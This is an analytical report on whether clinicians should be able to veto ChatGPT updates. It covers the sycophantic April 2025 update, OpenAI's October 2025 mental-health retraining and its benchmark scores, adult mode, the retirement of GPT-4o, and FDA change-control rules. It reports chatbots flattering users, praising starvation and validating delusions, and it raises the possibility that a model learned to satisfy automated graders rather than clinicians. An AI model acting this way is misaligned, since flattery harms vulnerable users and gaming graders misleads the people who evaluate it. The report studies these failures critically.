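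State governments have since taken up the question. In June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects that included sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed the same month, alleges that sycophancy is a design feature. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits by eight more states in October, which allege that the company hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The employees' accounts of the April update suggest that OpenAI did not set out to build a flattering model but chose the candidate that did best on measures that flattery improves. The lawsuits may bring out internal records that show whether OpenAI has blocked any updates since.

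### Would a clinician have stopped it?

If a psychiatrist had held a veto over HH, they would have had to find the fault by talking to the model, because there was no test for it. This would probably have worked. Ordinary users noticed the fault almost immediately, and a psychiatrist would also have known what to try, such as messages from someone who is proud of not eating or who has suddenly discovered a cosmic mission. If HH had answered badly in only one in 20 such conversations, a psychiatrist who held 50 of them would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one bad answer ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). "It praises starvation" is also much harder to overrule than "it feels off", and a psychiatrist with a veto could have blocked the update regardless of users' ratings.

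But the psychiatrist might never have received HH. OpenAI saw it as a minor improvement in personality and usefulness, and later admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. If the rule had covered only mental health updates, HH would still have been released. A psychiatrist who received only the test results would have seen acceptable safety scores and satisfied users.

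Even in conversation with the chatbot, the psychiatrist could easily have excused the fault. Therapists validate people's feelings deliberately, so a warm reply may look like good practice until the chatbot has responded just as warmly to every idea a person has for weeks. Review before release is poorly suited to finding that. The psychiatrist would also naturally have compared HH with GG, which was sycophantic too, so some of HH's bad answers would have looked like nothing new. The psychiatrist would then have had to block a popular update only for being more sycophantic than GG.

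A psychiatrist would probably have stopped HH if they had chosen the test conversations and could refuse without statistical proof, but probably not if they had reviewed only the paperwork. However, the Model Behavior team seems to have recognised the problem without clinical training, and it too could have stopped the update if it had had a veto. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for letting hands-on reviewers block a release than for requiring those reviewers to be clinicians. A clinician could still have explained why over-the-top validation was dangerous, which might have changed the decision even without a veto.

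If a clinician had vetoed HH, users would have avoided about four days of it and kept GG, the version they returned to when HH was withdrawn. A clinician would have needed the veto a month earlier, or the power to withdraw a version already in use, to protect people from GG.

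## The ChatGPT update tested by 170 clinicians in October 2025

Six months after the flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI took much more care over how ChatGPT answered people in distress. It retrained its default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better when people showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked about suicide or self-harm, or seemed too attached to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians did a good deal of work on the update, but none of them seems to have had the power to stop it. OpenAI released the new version on 3 October and announced on 27 October that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common.

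### What the clinicians did

The 170 clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI called them mental health experts, although they included primary care practitioners as well as psychiatrists and psychologists. It did not explain how it recruited them or how many worked on each task, so one clinician might have rated hundreds of replies while another gave general feedback once.

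Much of the work went into written guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each describes a kind of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. The emotional reliance guide, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI built the guides and had outside experts review them. Clinicians also wrote model answers and rated replies from different models.

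In an example OpenAI published, a frightened user wrote that aircraft were targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The new model replied that no aircraft or outside force could do that, led the person through calming exercises and suggested talking to a professional, a friend or a crisis line. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether to contradict someone in that state so flatly, so it matters who writes the guide.

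OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. This saves work, but a mistake in a taxonomy could easily go unnoticed, because the model would learn the mistake and then be graded as correct for repeating it.

OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and the clinicians endorsed this choice. The update's three areas did not include eating disorders, even though the chatbot Tessa had already handled them badly. OpenAI included scores for eating disorders in its first set of tests for users under 18, in August 2026. On difficult cases, GPT-5.5 Instant had given acceptable replies 64% of the time, compared with 81% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

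Mental health experts also guided the decision to route many conversations that showed acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models, according to OpenAI (2025). This may have suited some people better than others, judging by the safety test scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). On difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the October version of GPT-5 Instant gave acceptable replies 94% of the time, against 47% for the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. On the two self-harm tests, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher, with 96% against 89% and 98% against 94%. If the router had been using GPT-5 Thinking, some suicidal users now got a faster answer from a model with a slightly lower score. The experts may well have thought the speed worth it, but OpenAI did not report what they advised.

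OpenAI did not list approving the release among the clinicians' jobs, and it did not say whether they had finished rating the new model's replies before 3 October.

### How much the replies improved

The figure of 65% to 80% comes from real conversations. OpenAI estimated how often replies from the new version of ChatGPT fell short of the taxonomies, compared with the version released on 15 August. The rate was about 65% lower in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% lower for suicide and self-harm, and 80% lower for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the difference matters because more than a million people a week may be talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The self-harm figure also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI added at the time, so the fall was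 not due to retraining alone.

OpenAI also tested both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had automated graders mark the replies. The share of replies that complied with the taxonomies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and related problems, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones found smaller gains. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in mental health conversations, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

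The two sets of results are hard to compare because the clinicians' figures are relative to GPT-4o and the graders' are relative to the August version of GPT-5. Still, the graders' rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means 89% fewer undesired replies, more than twice the improvement that the clinicians saw. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at this kind of conversation, so one would expect the comparison with GPT-4o to show the larger improvement.

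Disagreement among the clinicians explains some of this. They reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Even people who guessed would often agree, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI described the agreement as fair but did not give a kappa. If the clinicians rejected half of the replies, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rejected a fifth, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be at most 0.28.

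A clinician who signed off alone would disagree with a colleague on about one difficult reply in four. A comparison of two models over 1,800 replies is more reliable, but disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician independently misjudged 15% of replies. Two clinicians would then agree on 74.5% of replies ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$), which is about what OpenAI found. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, these clinicians would report a fall from 66% to 21%, a 69% reduction.

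That is still well above 39%. The clinicians may have judged harder conversations, or GPT-4o may have handled them better than the August version of GPT-5 did. The new model may also have learned to satisfy OpenAI's graders more than it satisfied clinicians. OpenAI could have tested this by having clinicians and graders mark the same replies from the same two models and publishing both sets of results.

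### Why 92% is not a success rate

OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Many were very long conversations in which an earlier model had already given bad replies. A score of 92% means that the model failed 8% of these difficult tests. In ordinary use, the share of people with psychosis who get a bad answer is probably much lower, because most conversations are easier.

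Choosing cases this way also exaggerates improvement. Suppose two models each fail at random in one conversation in ten. A developer who tests them only on conversations that the older model failed will score it at 0% and the newer one at about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's tests were less extreme, but the August model's 27% was low partly because OpenAI had looked for failures when choosing cases. The clinicians' ratings and the estimates from real conversations both still suggest that the October model was better.

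OpenAI also wrote the definitions, picked the conversations, ran the graders and decided which results to publish. It keeps the tests for internal use, so outsiders cannot repeat them and have to use their own, as the Stanford and MIT researchers did with GPT-5. OpenAI deserves some credit for continuing to publish these scores when they fell.

A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a cold or useless answer can pass. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, criticised the mental health measures for checking only whether a model broke the rules, and saw no improvement on them in that model. In a later review, *GPT-5.6*, he argued that typical performance matters more than what a model does under adversarial prompts, and welcomed OpenAI's new estimates of how often its models produce forbidden content in a sample resembling real use.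 Both kinds of test are useful here, because a representative sample better shows how often things go wrong but includes very few people with psychosis.

### The same tests on later models

In October 2025 OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the safety tests it runs on every new model. It kept that promise, so the clinicians' work has affected the testing of models released long after they rated the October version. But OpenAI gives only automated scores in the mental health sections of the later system cards, with no new clinician ratings.

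Some of these gains were lost on 12 November, 16 days after the announcement, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it had made more conversational. The share of acceptable replies in test conversations fell from 94.4% to 88.3% for psychosis and mania, and from 98.6% to 94.5% for emotional reliance. OpenAI called these regressions slight, although the share of unacceptable replies had doubled for psychosis and mania and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance.

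OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% for psychosis and mania a month later. The test was now close to saturated. A saturated test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one because both score near the maximum, but it can still detect a decline, so it keeps some value as a regression test.

OpenAI introduced a new test design for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. The older tests used a fixed conversation, and graders marked only the final reply. In the new ones, another model plays a distressed user and responds to whatever the chatbot says, and every reply counts towards the score. This is closer to a real conversation, in which one poor answer can lead to another. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.2 Instant already scored 100% on the simulated mental health conversations, so that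 part of the new test had no room to show improvement.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the previous default model's score, then the new model's, in per cent. In the first two rows, "self-harm" means the test for messages that express an intention to self-harm.

| New model | Conversations | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Fixed | 27.3 → 92.6 | 50.7 → 97.6 | 87.4 → 93.3 |
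| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Fixed | 94.4 → 88.3 | 98.6 → 94.5 | 89.3 → 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | Fixed | 88.3 → 99.5 | 94.5 → 93.8 | 92.5 → 93.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Simulated | 100 → 98.5 | 95.2 → 99.2 | 92.0 → 91.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Simulated | 100 → 99.9 | 99.5 → 96.3 | 92.4 → 91.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Simulated | 99.1 → 98.1 | 98.9 → 96.1 | 96.7 → 90.1 |

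Both figures in a pair come from the same system card, because OpenAI changes its graders and test conversations over time and warns against comparing scores across cards. The August 2025 model, for example, scored 51% for emotional reliance in the October card and 69% in the November one. Some of the small differences in the table are probably due to chance. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that the fall in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant.

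OpenAI's progress has been least steady on self-harm. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026 raised the score from 85.2% to 96.7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol then lost more than half of that gain. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower on self-harm than the June update, Astra may still be below the June level. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, performed about as well as their predecessors.

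Users sometimes disliked how ChatGPT responded to them even when the model scored well. GPT-5.2, which had a near-perfect score, annoyed people by telling them to take a breath and that they were not broken. Data Phoenix reported complaints that it made unwarranted assumptions about users' states of mind, which had apparently led some of them to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks were unlikely to pick up such problems, but a therapist who had read a few dozen everyday chats might have noticed them.

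OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant less likely to treat every question as a crisis. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 on self-harm, in both fixed and simulated conversations. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of general health conversations, it was worse at handling possible emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone. The change of tone may not have caused these lower scores, but a chatbot that assumes fewer crises will probably miss some real ones. Clinicians face the same trade-off when they decide how readily to raise an alarm.

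### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Outside researchers had found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed slowly, and simulated conversations also help with this weakness. In October 2025 OpenAI tested the new model on long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that it remained reliable in more than 95% of them. In May 2026 OpenAI reported further training on cases involving suicide, self-harm and harm to others in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request.

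OpenAI says the share of safe replies in long test conversations rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Where the signs were spread over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's share of safe replies rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI again left out the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would still leave many bad replies, or from 60% to 90%.

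Across conversations, the update relies on safety summaries, which are temporary notes about earlier signs of risk. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a false note that someone had planned suicide could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in later conversations. The average does not show how common or serious the errors were. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

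The summaries do not yet cover delusions or emotional reliance. These are probably the problems most likely to grow over weeks of agreeable conversation.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the person intends, and reported significant gains. A clinician would also find these cases hard, because they would have to read the whole conversation before judging the last reply.

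### Whether a lower score ever stopped a release

OpenAI released every model in the table, and its system cards do not mention any being delayed by a low mental health score. But it publishes the cards with models it releases, so there would be no public record of a version that failed these tests and was never released. OpenAI evidently has some kind of pass mark. When GPT-5.2 did poorly on images related to self-harm, OpenAI examined the failures by hand, found that graders had wrongly marked some replies as bad, and concluded that the model met its "safety launch requirements". It did not publish those requirements alongside the scores.

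The August 2026 release is the clearest case of OpenAI going ahead despite a decline in performance. In simulated self-harm conversations, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous model, and OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. These figures count replies, so it is unclear how many conversations were affected. If each conversation had ten replies, 9.9% could mean that every reply broke policy in about one conversation in ten, or that one reply did in nearly every conversation.

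OpenAI went ahead because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users, the same reason it had given for releasing GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. This is better evidence than the user ratings that misled the company in April 2025, since it concerns what the chatbot wrote rather than whether people liked it. But it is still weak, because, as OpenAI itself had warned in the GPT-5.1 card, such trials are fairly small and bad replies are extremely rare, which leaves wide margins of error.

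OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a trial with a million messages would include about 500. If ChatGPT answered 1% of those badly, there would be five bad replies. A new model that gave eight would give 60% more, but nobody could distinguish that increase from chance.

A clinician with a veto might have approved or blocked GPT-5.6. It made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant and handled eating disorders in teenagers better, so blocking it would also have kept those improvements from users. The clinician might instead have asked for a short delay and more training on self-harm. That could have worked, judging by the June update, which had raised the self-harm score by more than 11 points within weeks of the previous version.

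OpenAI already uses some tests that can hold a model back. Before making GPT-6 Astra widely available to its staff as a coding agent, it introduced what it calls "blocking" evaluations of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. It has not described its mental health tests as blocking. If it made them blocking and let clinicians set the pass mark, clinicians would have something close to sign-off without having to read every new version's replies.

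## OpenAI's well-being council, adult mode and the retirement of GPT-4o

The clinicians who worked on the October 2025 update judged how ChatGPT replied to people in distress. OpenAI also makes larger decisions that affect the same people, such as whether to allow erotic conversations ("adult mode") and when to withdraw a model that users have grown attached to. It had a council of experts to advise on questions like adult mode. The council opposed adult mode, but OpenAI continued with the plan before shelving it about two months later. That winter OpenAI also retired GPT-4o, apparently without clinical advice on how to do so.

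### The council's members and powers

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025 with eight members, but its page *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) later listed six. Those six study subjects such as young people's use of social media, child development and digital treatments for depression. One, Robert Ross, began his career as a paediatrician and later ran a health foundation. OpenAI described none of the six as currently treating patients, though some may hold licences. The two founding members missing from the later list were Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology, and Sara Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist and the clearest case of a practising clinician among the eight.

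The council's membership drew immediate criticism, including in an article headlined *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. OpenAI already had clinicians in its Global Physician Network to test replies, while the council considered broader questions, such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations and what healthy use looks like at different ages.

The council's role was to advise and ask questions, and OpenAI kept responsibility for every decision. Such advice can still matter. Before formally creating the council, OpenAI asked some of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It credited them with making those messages more caring. But OpenAI had already decided to build parental controls, so the experts were helping it do something it wanted to do.

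### The dispute over adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation (*OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). The council had held one meeting by then, mainly to introduce its members to the product teams, and there is no sign that Altman had consulted it. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and promised that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to people in a mental health crisis.

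OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. When it briefed the council in January, the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the council's opposition as a vote, whereas Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it as a warning. Either way, OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead. On 29 January the company was still publicly promising a version of ChatGPT for adults.

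The concern about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age-estimation software at one point classed about 12% of under-18s as adults. The Journal put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week, so up to 12 million could have opened erotic chats, although many would never have tried. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system was foolproof.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying that other work was a higher priority for more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the newspaper reported that engineers had struggled to get reliable sexual content from models that had learned to avoid it, and that the models sometimes wrote about incest and bestiality. It also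 reported that some employees doubted the project fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for such a small gain. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

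### Whether the advice mattered

OpenAI ended up doing roughly what the council wanted, but the council's objections were probably not decisive. The company heard them in January and carried on, stopping only after the technical faults persisted and investors questioned the point of the feature. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar, told Axios (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026) that he saw the retreat primarily as a business decision, because a company seeking investors does not want legal or political uncertainty. In the same week, OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, and scaled back its shopping feature.

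The council may have contributed indirectly. Its warning became public in March, when OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and "sexy suicide coach" is the sort of phrase that alarms investors. If so, the advice had more effect after a newspaper reported it than it did in the meeting, and that effect depended on somebody talking to a reporter. OpenAI could give its advisers some of that influence, without giving them a veto, by publishing their advice and its reasons for rejecting it.

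Employees who raised concerns had similar difficulties. After OpenAI and MIT studied heavy ChatGPT use, safety researchers suggested prompting users to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team and that some colleagues thought the study too weak. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had criticised adult mode, left the company in disputed circumstances, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*.

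A veto would have ended work on adult mode in January. Users never received the feature anyway, but that was partly luck. OpenAI could have launched it against unanimous advice if its engineers had solved the technical problems sooner.

It is less obvious that clinicians should have the final say on such a question. They can judge how likely erotic chats are to deepen dependence, but whether adults may take that risk is partly a question of personal freedom, and psychiatrists have no special authority on that. The case for a veto is stronger when it concerns a clinical requirement for launch. For instance, a clinician could have refused approval until OpenAI showed that the model stopped sexual role-play when someone mentioned suicide. But the sign-off rule would have had to cover adult mode, which OpenAI had not announced as a mental health feature.

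### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update of April 2025, from ChatGPT. It first did so in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored the model for paying subscribers after many users objected. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February.

Some of the reactions to GPT-4o's removal in August sounded like grief. *The GPT-4o Shock (2025)* collects comments by Japanese and English speakers. A Japanese user had "cried all morning" and asked to be allowed to choose the old model again. An English speaker compared its removal to losing a companion. Others found GPT-5 worse at reasoning, or uneven. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human (2026)* studies the protests that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. One person addressed GPT-4o as Hugh and wished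 there had been a chance to say goodbye.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a clinical assessment of several GPT models, treats the movement as grief at the loss of an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. This explanation fits the person who missed Hugh, but not the people who complained about GPT-5's reasoning. Grief is also not a reason to ignore the protests, since a clinician would want to plan for it whether or not the replacement was better.

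OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Axios reported 900 million weekly users in March 2026, so that would be at most about 900,000 people a day, and fewer in practice because not everyone opens ChatGPT daily. The percentage was low partly because free users could not choose GPT-4o. The 900,000 would equal nearly 2% of the 50 million consumer subscribers in the same report. Neither percentage shows how many GPT-4o users relied on the model for emotional support.

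OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users. It said it had previously brought the model back because people preferred its warmth and needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. It said it had since given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It did not mention consulting clinicians about the withdrawal or offering extra help to people who were attached to the model. OpenAI may have consulted clinicians privately, but three months earlier it had described at length their part in the October update.

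According to OpenAI, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers had lost it. Developers could keep using it through the API. The oldest API version was due to end on 23 October 2026, and the whole model leaves the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Users with some technical skill could therefore keep talking to GPT-4o for most of the year, while equally attached users without that skill had about two weeks' notice.

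The protests continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles (2026)* sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. The largest group, about 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Another theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacements were ready. The posts came from people who cared enough to campaign, so they are good evidence of what upset the most attached users but not of how the average user felt.

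In October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that people could run the model themselves, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). This would spare OpenAI the cost of running it, but OpenAI could no longer correct the copies people were using, so a clinician who worried about the model's sycophancy would have good reason to object. A month later, users were complaining about the retirement of GPT-5.6, Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

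### Companions that changed overnight

The best-known earlier case involved Replika, an app whose chatbot companions many users treat as friends or partners. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play, and chatbots that had been affectionate the day before began to reject users' advances. After an outcry, the company restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February.

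In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions to the update as a natural experiment, then ran experiments to test their explanation. People who felt that their companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Mourning is not an illness, and the study did not establish how many people came to clinical harm. The findings suggest that a company can cause a sense of loss by removing one feature, even if the companion keeps its name and appearance. Making a chatbot less flattering could have a similar effect on someone who had relied on its praise.

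Something similar happened in China in July 2026, when at least two large platforms deleted the companions users had built on the day new rules took effect. The rules forbid such services to encourage emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer"). A restaurant owner had known the date but never really thought about parting. When she wrote to her companion about dinner, she received an error message that it had been deleted. A student saw the notice 12 days beforehand and tried to save her companion, but could not transfer her chats because someone else had created the character. The rules were meant to protect people from dependence, but the deletions they apparently prompted hurt users who were already dependent.

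This strengthens the case for review before launch. If OpenAI had released adult mode and then found that it harmed people, it would have had to take the feature away from users who had formed attachments, as Replika's maker did. Removing the feature would not have returned those users to how they were before they became attached.

### Whether to keep or withdraw a model

Keeping GPT-4o probably left some people at greater risk, since GPT-5 did better in simulated crises, but withdrawing it took away something that some people used every day for comfort. These may often have been the same people, because somebody who talks to a chatbot for hours is both more exposed to its faults and more likely to miss it.

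Suppose that each further week of use causes harm $h$, and that withdrawing the model after $t$ weeks' notice causes distress $L(t)$, measured on the same scale. Waiting is better than withdrawing it at once if

$$L(0) - L(t) > h\,t$$

The benefit of delaying a model's retirement probably levels off once people have saved their conversations and got used to a replacement, but the harm from the old model continues. That favours a transition of weeks or a few months over keeping the model indefinitely. OpenAI published no estimates of this benefit or harm for GPT-4o, so a clinician asked to approve the retirement would first have had to ask for them.

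The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a poor transition by this standard. OpenAI gave more time to people who paid, regardless of how much they depended on the model. A distressed person on the free plan lost it with no transition, while a subscriber could grow more attached for another six months. A clinician might have closed GPT-4o to new users but kept it for a fixed period for anyone who already relied on it heavily, whichever plan they were on.

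### What a clinician could require

Longer notice would be the simplest condition. OpenAI promises developers at least three months' notice before it retires a chat model from the API, but gave ChatGPT's users 15 days. A clinician could have asked for the same three months and for a date other than the eve of Valentine's Day. The restaurant owner's experience shows that notice alone is not enough, and it also gives people time to dread the change. Letting them talk to the old and new models side by side and keep a copy of their conversations would be more useful.

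The new model also needs testing on conversations with people who miss the old one, including some who say they cannot go on without it. Many users will have such conversations, and a clinician could require the new model to pass these tests before the old one is retired. Its responses should take the loss seriously without pretending to come from the lost companion or treating every complaint as a crisis.

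Extra support would be harder to arrange. OpenAI's software already flags signs of heightened attachment, and the company could use them to decide whom to offer information about crisis lines and other help before the withdrawal, although some people would resent learning that a company had singled them out as dependent. OpenAI could also watch for a rise in conversations about suicide in the following weeks and be ready to restore access briefly. None of the studies of Keep4o or Replika tested whether such measures reduce distress, so a clinician would rely largely on experience with other losses, such as the end of therapy.

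If a model is actively dangerous, three months is too long, and the clinician would have to let the company withdraw it at once and insist on the support afterwards. In ordinary retirements, the power to delay would be more realistic than the power to refuse, since no clinician can expect a company to run an old model for ever. Even a short delay would have given GPT-4o's subscribers some of the extra time that OpenAI allowed its business customers.

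## How the FDA controls changes to medical device software

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to retire GPT-4o, but in the United States the maker of a medical device must review and approve every design change before using it. Significant changes also need authorisation from the FDA, either at the time of the change or through a plan agreed in advance. The rules don't require a clinician to approve changes, though a company can choose to give a clinician that power. They cover very few of the chatbots that people use for emotional support.

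### Why most chatbots fall outside the rules

A product is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency can infer the intended use from what a company says about a product, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. An app that takes people through a course of treatment for depression could therefore be a device even if a disclaimer says it is not one. But OpenAI offers ChatGPT for any use, and the fact that people confide in it does not by itself show that the company intended it as a treatment.

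In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software that its maker intends to encourage a healthy lifestyle and that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), updated that January, explains which claims a company can make under this exclusion. Changing a few words in a claim can change how the FDA treats a product. The third example in the table comes from the FDA's 2025 paper and the others from the wellness guidance.

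| What the maker claims | How the FDA treats the product |
|---|---|
| It helps people relax or manage stress | Wellness product |
| It tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness product |
| It offers a daily coping skill to people diagnosed with a psychiatric condition | Device, but the FDA does not currently enforce the rules |
| It helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device |

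The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over the third product. It considers such software low risk and does not enforce device requirements on it, but it could start doing so without a new law.

The wellness policy, too, covers only low-risk products, and the FDA seems to have written its test of risk with hardware in mind. The criteria are whether a product pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that could be dangerous without specific controls, such as a laser. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps and devices that stimulate the brain, but no chatbots. It is unclear whether the FDA would see a chatbot's capacity to encourage a suicidal person as this kind of danger.

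Rules based on claims also cover little of what happens in a conversation. The guidance counts helping people with weight-loss goals as a wellness purpose, so Tessa's diet tips would have been unremarkable in an app sold for weight loss. The FDA cautions that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

The law firm Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the January update allowed more flexibility in certain areas but did not rewrite the agency's policy, although some commentators took it as a sign of deregulation. Honigman's reading seems right for chatbots. The guidance goes into detail about wearable sensors that estimate things like blood pressure, but does not discuss chatbots.

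The FDA therefore reviews only a tiny part of the market. In its November 2025 paper, the FDA cited estimates that tens of thousands of apps offered to monitor or support mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, and none of them used AI. Most need a prescription, so a clinician decides whether a patient should use one, but that clinician has no say in how the maker later changes it.

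### The company must approve every change

A device maker must have a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and correcting its products. The FDA used to set most of the requirements itself, in Part 820 of its regulations. On 2 February 2026 it replaced most of them with ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the two sets of requirements as substantially similar.

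The system covers changes of every size. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats even a patch, hot fix or tweak as a design change. The system would therefore cover an edit to a system prompt, not only a new model.

Before using a change, the company has to verify it and, where appropriate, validate it. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, and validation means checking that the product meets its users' needs. If a chatbot gets a new button for calling a crisis line, the company would verify that the button dials the right number and validate that a frightened person can find it and understand what it does.

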